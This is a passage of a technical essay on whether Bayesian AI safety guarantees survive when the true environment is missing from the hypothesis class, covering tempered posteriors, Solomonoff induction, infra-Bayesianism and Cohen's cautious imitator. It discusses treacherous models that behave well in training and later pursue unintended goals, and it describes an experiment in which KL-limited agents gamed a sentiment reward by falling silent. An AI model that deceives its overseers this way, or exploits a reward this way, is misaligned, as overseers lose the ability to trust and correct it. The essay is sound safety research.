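For example, an even mixture of the 70% and 30% coins predicts heads with probability 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats per flip. If the real coin is fair, predicting with one of the two coins drawn at random gives an average loss of 0.780 nats. The two losses are equal only when the models in the posterior assign the observation the same probability. SafeBayes therefore favours learning rates at which the posterior is concentrated on models that predict well individually.

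In the regression experiment with the exact points, Grünwald and van Ommen tried 25 learning rates between 1 and 1/256. SafeBayes quickly found the right number of inputs and predicted far better than ordinary Bayes. It needed about twice as many points as when the class contained the truth, which is reasonable because half the points carry little information. Raising the number of possible inputs from 50 to 100 hardly affected SafeBayes. When the class was correct, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the main experiment. In a version that always used all 50 inputs, it did better than ordinary Bayes even when the class was correct, apparently because typical coefficients under the prior were much larger than the real ones.

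These results are encouraging, but they go beyond what has been proved. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the best approximation if the prior puts enough weight near it and the likelihood ratio between any two models has a fixed upper limit. Normal distributions violate the second condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to the regression experiment. The theorem also covers only the average of all the posteriors computed so far, not the latest one. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that this last restriction comes from the method of proof.

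SafeBayes can't repair the overconfidence when the two coin models are equally wrong. Each model has an expected log loss of 0.780 nats per flip, so every learning rate has the same expected total loss, and chance determines which rate SafeBayes selects.

### Comparing ways to choose the rate

Wu and Martin tested SafeBayes against three other ways of choosing η. Holmes and Walker's method matches the expected information gain from the data to what ordinary Bayes would gain if the model were correct. Lyddon and colleagues' method matches the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap, which estimates variability by resampling the data. Syring and Martin's method adjusts η until the 95% intervals contain the original best fit in about 95% of resampled datasets.

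The main test was a linear regression with four coefficients, in which the real noise depended on one of the inputs but the model assumed it was constant. Another version had noise with heavy tails. Wu and Martin generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of sample size and severity. They also fitted a logistic regression with the wrong curve to 500 datasets per combination, to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients report feeling better. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the right answer, for the most severe misspecification and 400 observations:

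| Problem | Syring and Martin | SafeBayes | Holmes and Walker | Lyddon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, uneven noise | 95% | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| Linear regression, heavy tails | 96% | 96% | 96% | 89% |
| Logistic regression, wrong curve | 24% | 29% | 23% | 24% |

Syring and Martin's method did best overall, which isn't surprising because it was the only one of the four designed to achieve this kind of coverage. Nobody has proved that it works in general.

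The logistic results matter more for safety. With 100 observations, the four methods had coverage of 73% to 75%, so quadrupling the data made all of them much worse. This happens because the wrong curve puts the centre of the posterior in the wrong place, and the interval narrows around it as the data accumulate. Changing η mostly changes the posterior's width, not its centre.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that once the posterior has concentrated on the best approximation, every η in a fixed positive range gives nearly the same predictions, even if the model is wrong. This is compatible with SafeBayes's success in the regression experiment, where the ordinary posterior had not yet concentrated.

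The chosen η may also change with the amount of data. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) simulated a regression that omitted a relevant input, with up to 5,000 observations. As the number of observations n grew, the η chosen by SafeBayes approached a constant, while the η chosen by Bayesian cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others, shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. With a constant η, the total weight of the evidence keeps growing with n, but with η = c/n, all n observations together count only as much as c observations would in an ordinary Bayesian update.

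### Changing what the posterior measures

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) justified these updates more generally, arguing that a learner who cares about a particular loss can replace the likelihood with that loss, multiplying the prior by e^(−η · total loss). Wu and Martin tried this on the medical problem, using the loss that directly defines the required improvement. Coverage at 400 observations rose from 24% to 96% with Syring and Martin's choice of η, but only from 29% to 62% with SafeBayes. Changing the loss moved the posterior to the right place, which changing the learning rate had not done.

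A loss could also protect the hypothesis that was right about the danger of carbon monoxide but was slightly worse at predicting the pressure gauge. If the trainee scored hypotheses only on their predictions about carbon monoxide, thousands of pressure readings wouldn't count against it. However, someone would have to decide in advance which observations are relevant to danger.

Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior is based on the probability that a model would produce data close to the observations, rather than exactly those observations. This allows for some error in the model, and the posterior never becomes certain, however much data arrives. A generalized posterior with a shrinking learning rate can approximate it. If all the evidence counted as at most eight flips, an imitator with α = 0.001 could never drop either the 70% or the 30% model of its mentor. It would never be overconfident,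 but it would query the mentor 40% of the time forever, even if the correct 50% model were also in its class.

Huggins and Miller's bagged posterior averages the ordinary posteriors from many datasets, each resampled with replacement from the original data. When the data come from a fair coin and both hypotheses are wrong, different resampled datasets may favour different hypotheses, so the average is usually less extreme. For large datasets, the bagged posterior of the 70% coin is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. After 10,000 flips, a guardrail with α = 0.05 would therefore keep only one coin in its top set in about 10% of runs, compared with 98% for ordinary Bayes. However, bagging in this form assumes that observations are interchangeable. Resampling an agent's history this way would destroy the order of events, which its hypotheses may depend on.

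The most relevant recent proposal is the predictively oriented posterior of McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*. Let Q be a set of weights on the hypotheses. The ordinary posterior is the Q that minimizes

[the Q-weighted average of the hypotheses' total log-losses] + KL(Q ‖ prior).

The predictively oriented posterior, in its simplest form, minimizes

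[the total log-loss of the Q-weighted mixture] + KL(Q ‖ prior).

When no single hypothesis is adequate, this posterior can settle on a lasting mixture of hypotheses. It is motivated by the idea that scientists shouldn't become more certain of a model when they see more of the same data it can't explain. McLatchie and colleagues prove that if some mixture outperforms every individual hypothesis, their posterior eventually predicts better than the ordinary or generalized one.

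With the two wrong coin models and a fair mentor, each model's weight settles near one half. The guardrail keeps its cautious estimate of 0.7, and the imitator keeps both models and chooses heads half the time overall, as the mentor would. This prevents the failure that tempering only delays, but the imitator never stops asking the mentor for help.

The predictively oriented imitator may also keep querying the mentor when it doesn't need to. Suppose the class contains coins that land heads 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, with equal prior weights, and the mentor is a fair coin. The prior mixture predicts heads with probability 0.5, so the weights barely change as the flips accumulate. Ordinary Bayes would identify the fair coin and stop querying, while the predictively oriented imitator would query 40% of the time forever. The predictive guarantee holds here, but an agent that decides when to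 defer by measuring disagreement among its hypotheses also needs to learn which one is true.

These posteriors are also hard to compute, since no formula gives their weights directly. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues, 2026) approximates them with groups of m models, and the KL error shrinks at least as fast as 1/m when the other settings are fixed. With log-loss, the approximation is a tempered Bayesian posterior over equally weighted mixtures of m models. In effect, the method expands the hypothesis class to include mixtures. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) extends the idea to systems whose hidden state changes over time. Such systems are closer to an agent's situation than independent coin flips are.

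Expanding the class this way helps only when a mixture is close to the truth. If the mentor chose heads 80% of the time, no mixture of the 30% and 70% models could match him. The predictively oriented posterior would concentrate on the 70% model, and the imitator would stop asking him while its predictions were still wrong.

### The guarantees when the truth is present

Tempering doesn't weaken the safety proofs' protection of a true hypothesis. By the definition of the generalized posterior,

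1 / w_η(μ | h) = the sum over ν of [w(ν)/w(μ)] · [ν(h)/μ(h)]^η.

Each new observation x multiplies each likelihood ratio by ν(x | h)/μ(x | h), whose average under μ is at most 1. For η between 0 and 1, the average of a power is never more than the power of the average, so the average of [ν(x | h)/μ(x | h)]^η is also at most 1. The whole sum therefore can't grow on average, which makes it a supermartingale. The earlier betting argument still applies, so the probability that the truth's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

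This covers a learning rate fixed in advance, but SafeBayes chooses η from the data. Using the same inequality on the prior-weighted sum gives

w_η(μ | h) ≥ w(μ) · [μ(h)/ξ(h)]^η,

where ξ is still the ordinary Bayesian prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) never reaches 1/δ. On those histories, the truth's posterior stays above w(μ) · δ^η for every η between 0 and 1 at once, so it doesn't matter how anyone chose the rate.

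For a fixed η, the bound on the probability that the imitator ever drops its mentor's true policy improves from α/w(π^d) to (α/w(π^d))^(1/η) if α is below w(π^d). With α = 0.001 and a prior weight of one third, η = 0.1 lowers the bound from 0.003 to about 6 × 10⁻²⁶.

The pessimistic agent benefits too, because the false world-model μ_E keeps the same weight relative to μ until event E happens, whatever the learning rate. In the earlier example, with c_E = 0.01, a prior weight of one in a million and a 1% chance of failure, the largest allowed value of 1 − β rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 6 × 10⁻⁹. The agent must still be extremely pessimistic, since tempering can't compensate for small prior weights.

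The drawback is slower learning. With the true 50% model in its class, an imitator with η = 0.1 needs roughly ten times as many queries to rule out the 30% and 70% models as one using the standard update. The performance theorems would also need new proofs, because Cohen and Hutter's proof treats the agent's predictions as one probability distribution over whole histories, and predictions from a generalized posterior don't multiply together in that way.

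### The guarantees when it is missing

When the class contains only the 70% and 30% models, the imitator with α = 0.001 behaves as follows:

| η | Lead at which one model drops out | Average queries before this happens (fair mentor) | Chance of settling on the worse model (51% mentor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 81 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 6,724 | 3.6% |
| 0.01 | 816 | 665,856 | Less than 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last column shows that a low enough learning rate helps when one model is slightly better, because it gives the imitator time to find that model. In this example, η = 0.1 has the same effect as keeping ordinary Bayes and lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻³⁰.

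But the better model is still bad, since it assigns heads a probability of 70% when the true probability is 51%. If the mentor is fair, the extra 6,643 queries delay the failure but don't improve the final predictions.

The guardrail shows the same pattern when tails causes harm. With α = 0.05, ordinary Bayes underestimated the risk in about 38% of runs after 100 flips. Setting η = 0.1 lowers that share to about 0.02%, but it rises to 36% after 10,000 flips and 49% after a million. With η = 0.1, the odds of the trainee's hypothesis about carbon monoxide take about 96 days to fall a millionfold, instead of just under ten. This delay could be enough if someone will inspect the boiler within a month, but it isn't enough for an agent that has to stay safe indefinitely.

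No learning rate η helps if the boiler has a cracked heat exchanger and the trainee has never heard of one. Lowering η moves her back towards her prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which also gives the actual fault no probability. If all three of her explanations imply that opening the casing is safe, changing η won't make them disagree about that.

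## Is a class of all computable environments large enough?

The trainee couldn't consider a cracked heat exchanger because she had never heard of one. The designer of an idealized agent could avoid such gaps by including every hypothesis that a computer program can express. This is the strongest defence of realizability, and Cohen and Hutter rely on it when they call the assumption innocuous for the class of all "semicomputable" world-models. It's a good answer to the objection that the class omits the true environment, at least while the agent is the only learner of its kind. But in a class this large, the true hypothesis starts with a tiny prior weight and has many rivals that match it exactly until something new happens.

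### Every program, weighted by its length

A world-model is semicomputable if, for each of its probabilities, a program can produce estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value. The class of such models covers any physical law or human habit that a computer could simulate, with or without randomness. It includes models in which the heat exchanger is cracked and models in which a boiler fails only on Tuesdays.

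Every program is a finite string of symbols, so a numbered list can include them all, and each can have a positive weight while the weights still sum to one. The set of all conceivable environments is too large to list this way, so any prior over it must give most of them zero weight.

The usual prior gives a model the weight 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. This is a version of Occam's razor, since each extra bit of length halves the weight. Bayesian prediction with this class and prior is called Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

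The small weights weaken the prediction guarantee surprisingly little. Suppose the shortest accurate model of everything the trainee will ever observe takes up one megabyte, or eight million bits. The bound on prediction error depends on the logarithm of the weight, so it comes to about 5.5 million nats over all time. But the safety bounds depend on the weight itself. If a model of the supervisor were equally long, α would need about 2.4 million zeros after the decimal point for the imitator to have less than a 1% chance of ever dropping that model. The bound in Theorem 11 would require a similarly extreme β for the pessimistic agent.

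The choice of programming language matters too. A fixed translation program can convert one language into another, so changing the language changes every weight by at most a fixed factor. Theorists usually ignore this factor, but it can be large. A 100-bit translator could reduce the true environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. That would add only 69 nats to the prediction bound, but it would shrink the largest safe α by the same factor of 10³⁰.

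### Approximations of unknown quality

No program can carry out exact inference with this class. At any moment, a real computer has run only finitely many programs for a finite time, and a program that has produced nothing so far may still output the correct probabilities. The agent's estimates improve with more computing, but it can't tell how good they are yet. The truth might be missing from its top set because the computer hasn't run the right program for long enough. In practice the agent uses a smaller class than the theorem assumes, and that class may not contain the truth.

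Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is intractable because they assume so little. They hope that tractable approximations will preserve their results in practice, and they expect any progress in approximating Bayesian reasoning to also help their agent. A designer could also limit how long each model may run, but then the true model has to run within that limit, even if it includes the mentor's brain and every computer that the agent might encounter.

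### A model of the world outside the computer

*Embedded Agency* objects that an agent can't hold an exact model of a world that contains the agent. Cohen gives two replies in his 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The first is that an imitator models only the demonstrator and can be larger than the demonstrator.

His second reply covers agents that model the whole world. Suppose the walls of the agent's computer never break while it is running. Then "the actual world" and "the actual world outside the computer, given that the walls don't break" make the same predictions about everything the agent observes. A Bayesian agent can treat either as the truth, and the second doesn't have to include the agent.

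This is a good reply as long as the environment cannot alter the agent itself. However, an agent's actions could damage its own hardware or lead someone to rewrite its code, and a model that assumes this cannot happen may be wrong about what follows. A designer worried about catastrophes would probably want the guarantee to cover those actions too.

### Worlds that contain other learners

Isolating the agent from the outside world doesn't help if that world contains something as hard to predict as the agent. No program can compute exactly what an ideal agent with a universal class will do, so a world containing a second such agent is generally not in the first agent's class. Adding the second agent to that class changes what the first has to reason about, and therefore what the second has to predict.

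Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Kalai and Lehrer (1993), who studied players who repeat a known game forever and have Bayesian beliefs about each other's strategies. If those beliefs give positive probability to how the others actually play, the players learn to predict one another, and their play approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

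Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in their class cooperates until a chosen round or until the other player defects, then defects forever. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 10 may do best by starting in round 9, which is also a strategy in the class. But this class is tiny, and several later papers proved that various richer classes can't work.

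If each player's program simulates the others, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) by using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that a program can query about whether another program will produce a given output with probability above p, even if the other program also queries the oracle. The oracle answers correctly when the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random when it equals p.

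The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing "heads" is above one half, then print "tails" if the oracle returns yes and "heads" if it returns no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program prints "heads" with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

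The class of strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle includes every computable strategy and best responses to beliefs about the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It concentrated on unknown games and on players that act on a hypothesis sampled from their posterior. The 2025 paper proves that ordinary Bayesian players converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in known repeated games. It also proves that in any computable game, even an unknown one, there are sampling strategies whose probability of being within ε of a best response approaches one. A program without an oracle can approximate these strategies arbitrarily closely, but again nobody can tell how close it has come.

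This is an impressive answer to the claim that realizability must fail when agents model one another, but it's less useful as a safety guarantee. The players all share one oracle, so an ideal agent using a different oracle might still be outside the class. The theorem about unknown games concerns how well players eventually do from wherever they have ended up, which may be after a disaster. Wyeth and colleagues prove their results for players that maximize expected reward or sample a hypothesis, so a pessimistic agent that asks for help would need its own proof.

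### Rivals that match the truth until it matters

A universal class contains infinitely many models that make the same predictions as the true one until a certain event and different predictions afterwards. One such model, μ_E, protects the pessimistic agent. But an imitator is in danger if it believes a model in which the mentor suddenly does something catastrophic.

Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* presents the cautious imitator as a way to limit this danger. The inner alignment problem is the risk that a learning process produces a system with unintended goals, which might behave well until it has an opportunity to pursue them. If one of the imitator's hypotheses behaves this way, its predictions will differ from the true model's when it starts to pursue those goals, and the imitator will ask for help. Much of the debate in the comments was about how often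 the imitator would have to ask.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case with N equally probable models of the mentor, one of them true, and N decisions. At one decision, every false model predicts the same catastrophic action, and only the true model predicts a different one. At each of the others, a single false model's prediction differs from the rest. The imitator can't tell whether the model that differs is the true one, so it has to query the mentor every time. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to one divided by the true model's prior probability, which Christiano expected to be extremely small.

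Cohen accepted this as a worst case but found it "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. If the agent's first observation were a paragraph of text, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would probably have predicted something else. As long as each observation eliminates a good share of these models, the number of queries grows only logarithmically. After that, the important quantity is the truth's weight relative to the weight of treacherous models that could predict just as well.

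Kosoy sketched an algorithm that depends on this comparison. Let δ be a lower bound on the truth's prior weight, and ε an upper bound on the combined weight of the treacherous models. The mentor always chooses between two options and never chooses at random. The predictor adds up the weight of the surviving models behind each option, and asks the mentor only if both options have some support and the totals differ by no more than ε. Early queries each eliminate about half of the remaining weight, and each later query eliminates at least one model with a weight of δ or more. The number of queries is therefore on the order of

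log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With δ = 10⁻¹² and ε = 10⁻⁹, this is roughly a thousand queries, compared with about a trillion in Christiano's hard case. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the question for mentors who don't act randomly, and expected the second term to become (ε/δ)² for those who do. But he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the number of queries impractically large.

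The ratio could be that large because some programs in the class simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who might predict the agent's observations to mislead it later. An honest model of the universe has to specify both its laws and where in the universe the agent's observations come from, which takes extra bits. A malign model may save some of those bits if the simulated inhabitants target AI systems at influential moments, because this helps to explain why the agent is at such a moment. Kosoy at first doubted that this could matter much, then conceded the point and proposed a different prior that would remove the advantage. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, but Kosoy thought most flaws would affect ε and δ about equally.

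Two participants also disagreed about whether realizability was the weak point. One thought it was irrelevant, because a deceptive model only needs to have more prior weight than the true model and behave identically in training. The other replied that realizability lets us treat the true environment as a draw from the prior. If training environments are also draws from that prior, a model can't distinguish training from deployment, so it can't behave well only in training. The first then agreed that realizability was the difficulty, but seriously questioned whether the assumption applies in practice.

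In a universal class, realizability is easy to satisfy in theory, so the ratio ε/δ is probably the more serious problem. If the rival environments whose predictions have matched the true environment's so far have 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight, its posterior can't rise above about 10⁻³⁰ until their predictions start to differ. Even after a long period in which only the mentor acts, a 1% chance of failure would require an α of about 10⁻³².

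### Staying close to an imitator that rules nothing out

Edited copies cause a different problem when a designer uses an imitator to restrain another agent. Developers often train a language model to earn more reward while penalizing its KL divergence from a base model trained only to predict text. The penalty is meant to keep the agent's behaviour close to what a person might do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator with a universal class, even though the class contains the true policy.

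One reason is that KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose the supervisor would never restart a boiler with a blocked flue, but the imitator has never seen this situation and gives restarting a probability of 0.001. KL(supervisor ‖ imitator) is about 0.001. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator incurs no penalty, yet KL(agent ‖ supervisor) is infinite, because the agent sometimes restarts the boiler and the supervisor never would.

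The main theorem describes a much larger loophole. Let E be an event that has never happened, and let π be a policy that earns nearly as much reward as possible, however dangerously. For every model of the demonstrator, the class contains a copy that switches to π once E has happened. If the switch adds Δ bits, these copies, like the pessimistic agent's zero-reward copies, together keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the posterior until E happens. The agent can therefore wait for E and follow π from then on, at a total KL cost of at most Δ bits, where

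Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d.

The K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the agent's objective, v is the value π must exceed, and ξ(h) is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through policies.

If Δ were 50 bits, the total would be about 35 nats, or 0.000035 nats per action over a million actions. A per-action limit that looks strict may therefore allow a complete change of behaviour. More training data barely helps, because some simple events will still not have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

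They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral. Another model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward depended on that score. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 10 nats, an agent can always do something that Mixtral, as the teacher, would do once in about 22,000 conversations. With 20 nats, it can always do something Mixtral would do once in about 485 million.

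The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the 20-nat agents used much of their budget early on to establish mutual silence, which then took little of the budget to continue. The 10-nat agents established it only some of the time. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time, and above that of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents.

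Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who behaves like this. If so, the agents were further from the human data than from Mixtral, as the theory would suggest. But Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the silence was simple for reasons other than high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. The experiment covered only six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

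One proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base model. That imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its top models assigns to it. If the demonstrator's true policy is among those models, an agent's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. Sometimes no action will fit within the limit, and the agent will have to ask for help.

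This proof also assumes realizability and, with a universal prior, needs an extremely small α. No one yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be progress toward this, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations.

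## Can safety be proved without assuming the truth is in the class?

A designer who can't specify the true environment may still be able to state some facts about it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, bases an agent's decisions on such partial descriptions. Other researchers assume that similar situations call for similar actions, or ask only that the agent do about as well as the best policy in an imperfect class. These assumptions can be easier to satisfy than realizability, but the theorems they support are weaker, and most of them limit lost reward, not the chance of a disaster.

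### Hypotheses that leave things open

An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for every possible observation. Infra-Bayesianism instead borrows from imprecise probability, as Kosoy explained in episode 14 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022). Each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that includes all mixtures of its members. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution of each observation lies in the set. That distribution can be a different member of the set each time, and it can depend on everything the agent has done so far.

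*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates credal sets with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is red. Suppose a person's credal set puts the chance of red anywhere from 40% to 60%. Judged by its worst case, the bet is worth $40, and so is the matching bet on black. If the urn were known to hold 50 balls of each colour, either bet would be worth $50. People usually have preferences like these, but no single probability of red can justify them, because it would make the two bets on the first urn worth $100 in total.

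The agent applies the same worst-case rule to its actions. The guaranteed value of a hypothesis h is

V(h) = the maximum over actions x of [the lowest expected reward for x under any distribution in h(x)].

After T rounds, the agent's regret against a true hypothesis h is T · V(h) minus its expected total reward.

If every credal set contains just one distribution, h is an ordinary hypothesis. At the other extreme, the hypothesis "anything can happen" is true in every environment, so a designer can always include a true hypothesis. But its guaranteed value may be zero, which any behaviour would achieve. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a learner with low regret against every true hypothesis will earn roughly the highest of their guaranteed values, or more. The designer therefore needs a true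 hypothesis with a worthwhile guaranteed value, but that hypothesis can describe the world incompletely.

### A road that jams whenever the app recommends it

Suppose our trainee uses a navigation app to drive to her jobs. The short road scores 1 when it's clear and 0 when it's jammed, and the ring road always scores 0.6. Thousands of other drivers use the same app and get the same advice, so the short road jams whenever the app recommends it and is clear otherwise.

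The app uses Bayes' rule. Each of its hypotheses gives the short road a fixed probability of being clear each day, whatever the app recommends, and the app starts with a uniform prior over that probability. Sensors report the state of the road daily. When the estimated probability rises above 0.6, the app recommends the short road, the road jams, and the estimate falls. The app then recommends the ring road, the short road is clear, and the estimate rises again.

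In the long run the short road is clear on 60% of days, and those are exactly the days when everyone takes the ring road. The trainee averages 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but she would have averaged 0.6 if she had ignored the app and always taken the ring road. The app's estimate matches the overall frequency but doesn't help her choose a road.

Now suppose the app uses two partial hypotheses. One is that the ring road averages 0.6 and anything may happen on the short road. The other is that the short road is clear 80% of the time when the app recommends it and anything may happen on the ring road. The short-road hypothesis has the higher guaranteed value, so the app recommends the short road first. After nine jams in a row, which would have a probability of about one in two million under that hypothesis, the app drops it and recommends the ring road from then on. Over 1,000 days the trainee averages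 about 0.595.

A Bayesian app would also do well if one of its hypotheses were that the road jams whenever the app recommends it, but someone would have to think of that hypothesis first. The ring-road hypothesis is true no matter how the other drivers behave. However, simpler methods for adversarial problems would work just as well with only two roads. Kosoy designed the framework mainly for cases with too many actions to try them all.

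### The regret bounds

One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the average number of trips but not the split. The usual theories don't apply because there are infinitely many possible timings, and drivers may change their behaviour abruptly when a light's duration crosses a threshold.

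Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It finds the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the set. Then it discards the hypotheses that don't fit and starts again. After N rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ R · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N / S + C · D_Z².

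D_Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis, D_W is the number of equations it imposes, and C is the range of possible rewards. R depends on how the hypotheses are scaled. S is small when the outcomes that satisfy a hypothesis's equations barely touch the region of possible outcomes. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. It grows with √N, so running four times as long roughly halves the bound on average regret per round.

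This result needs fairly restrictive assumptions. Hypotheses can constrain only the average outcome, and only through linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on the unknown parameters. Kosoy found that simple hypotheses of the form "the average reward is at least this much" often lead to poor regret bounds. This is a drawback because many of the claims a designer can safely make about the world are inequalities.

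Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to general classes and replace D_Z² with D_Z in the linear case. A credal set doesn't give the data a single likelihood, so instead of an ordinary posterior they use an algorithm that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a trader who starts with some money and bets against the market's forecast. If a hypothesis is true and the forecast is far from its credal set, its trader profits on average. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the total money constant whatever happens. A trader who kept winning would end up with more than this total, which is impossible, so the forecasts must approach the credal sets of the true hypotheses.

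With probability at least 1 − δ, the total forecasting error over all rounds is at most ln(2n/δ) for n hypotheses. For δ = 0.05, this is about 17.5 for a million hypotheses and about 31 for a trillion, so a large class requires little extra data, as with ordinary Bayes. The market also needs a trader that bets that the forecasts are too high. Suppose a true hypothesis implies that an action earns at least 0.7, the action actually earns 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. This forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, but it could still lead the agent to choose badly.

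Appel and Kosoy also cover problems with changing states, where each action in a state permits a set of distributions over the next state. With T episodes, S states, A actions and H steps per episode, they prove a bound of about H · √(S³AT). An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so the new one is smaller when T is large, although it grows faster with the number of states. But each episode starts afresh, so no mistake can have permanent effects.

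*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for any of this, in the special case where the actions and outcomes both form balls and the rewards are linear. A simplified version of their learner repeats each action for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n. It stores what it has learned as an ellipsoid and enlarges it only when an average falls outside. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a fixed factor, so there can be only a few of them. The simplified learner's regret over T rounds is about n + T/√n, which is lowest when n is around T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. The full algorithm achieves √T, which no learner can beat by more than logarithmic factors.

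The learner may never discover everything the true hypothesis allows, since the environment may show only some of the behaviour it allows. The learner loses nothing by not learning about behaviour that never occurs. However, Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of their special case are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them probably don't exist.

### Low regret is not safety

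The navigation app learned that the short road was bad by sending everyone into nine traffic jams. Kosoy's algorithm and Kosoy and Pathak's simplified algorithm explore optimistically, trying whatever would be best under the most favourable assumptions that still fit the data. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm weighs the regret its choices might cause against the information they would provide. If the boiler kept cutting out, any of these learners might restart it to see what happened. The pessimistic agent instead takes the worst case across its plausible hypotheses, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner does so only within each hypothesis.

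In these bandit problems, the outcomes that a hypothesis allows depend only on the current action, so no hypothesis can describe a boiler restart today that ruins every day afterwards. Infra-Bayesianism is not offered as a solution to traps. Using credal sets as a pessimistic agent's hypotheses seems natural, but the resulting agent would need its own safety proof.

Critics also object that low regret guarantees little even where mistakes are recoverable. Suppose the trainee's daily reward is the average of her road score and a score for her tips, and her tips average 0.8. If the only true hypothesis is about the ring road, it allows for tips of zero, so its guaranteed value is (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3. Sitting in a jam every day would earn her (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4, so she would have no regret and the theorem would be satisfied, although the ring road would have earned her 0.7.

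Defenders reply that the bound permits this behaviour but doesn't cause it, since a sensible algorithm would take the jammed road only if some plausible hypothesis implied that it was worthwhile. They may be right about how such algorithms behave, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Attempts to state a stricter requirement that would forbid this behaviour have so far run into difficulties.

Adding a hypothesis that tips average 0.8 would raise the guaranteed value to 0.7, but the hypothesis has to specify the period. Good and bad spells that grow longer and longer will eventually refute a hypothesis about every 100 days, and she can't test one about her whole career until it is over. Critics make the broader complaint that hypotheses may need an infeasible amount of detail before they guarantee anything useful. Defenders correctly answer that a Bayesian needs even more detail, since each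 of its hypotheses has to describe everything, but this leaves open whether a class of partial hypotheses small enough for a real agent would be informative enough.

Ordinary Bayesian methods sometimes learn partial regularities too. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane studied a sequence in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow any pattern, even one that no program could produce. In 2011 they proved that a version of Solomonoff induction eventually predicts those zeros with near certainty, even though the whole sequence may not be in its class. They left open whether it also learns the right probability when those bits are random, for example when each is 0 with probability 80%.

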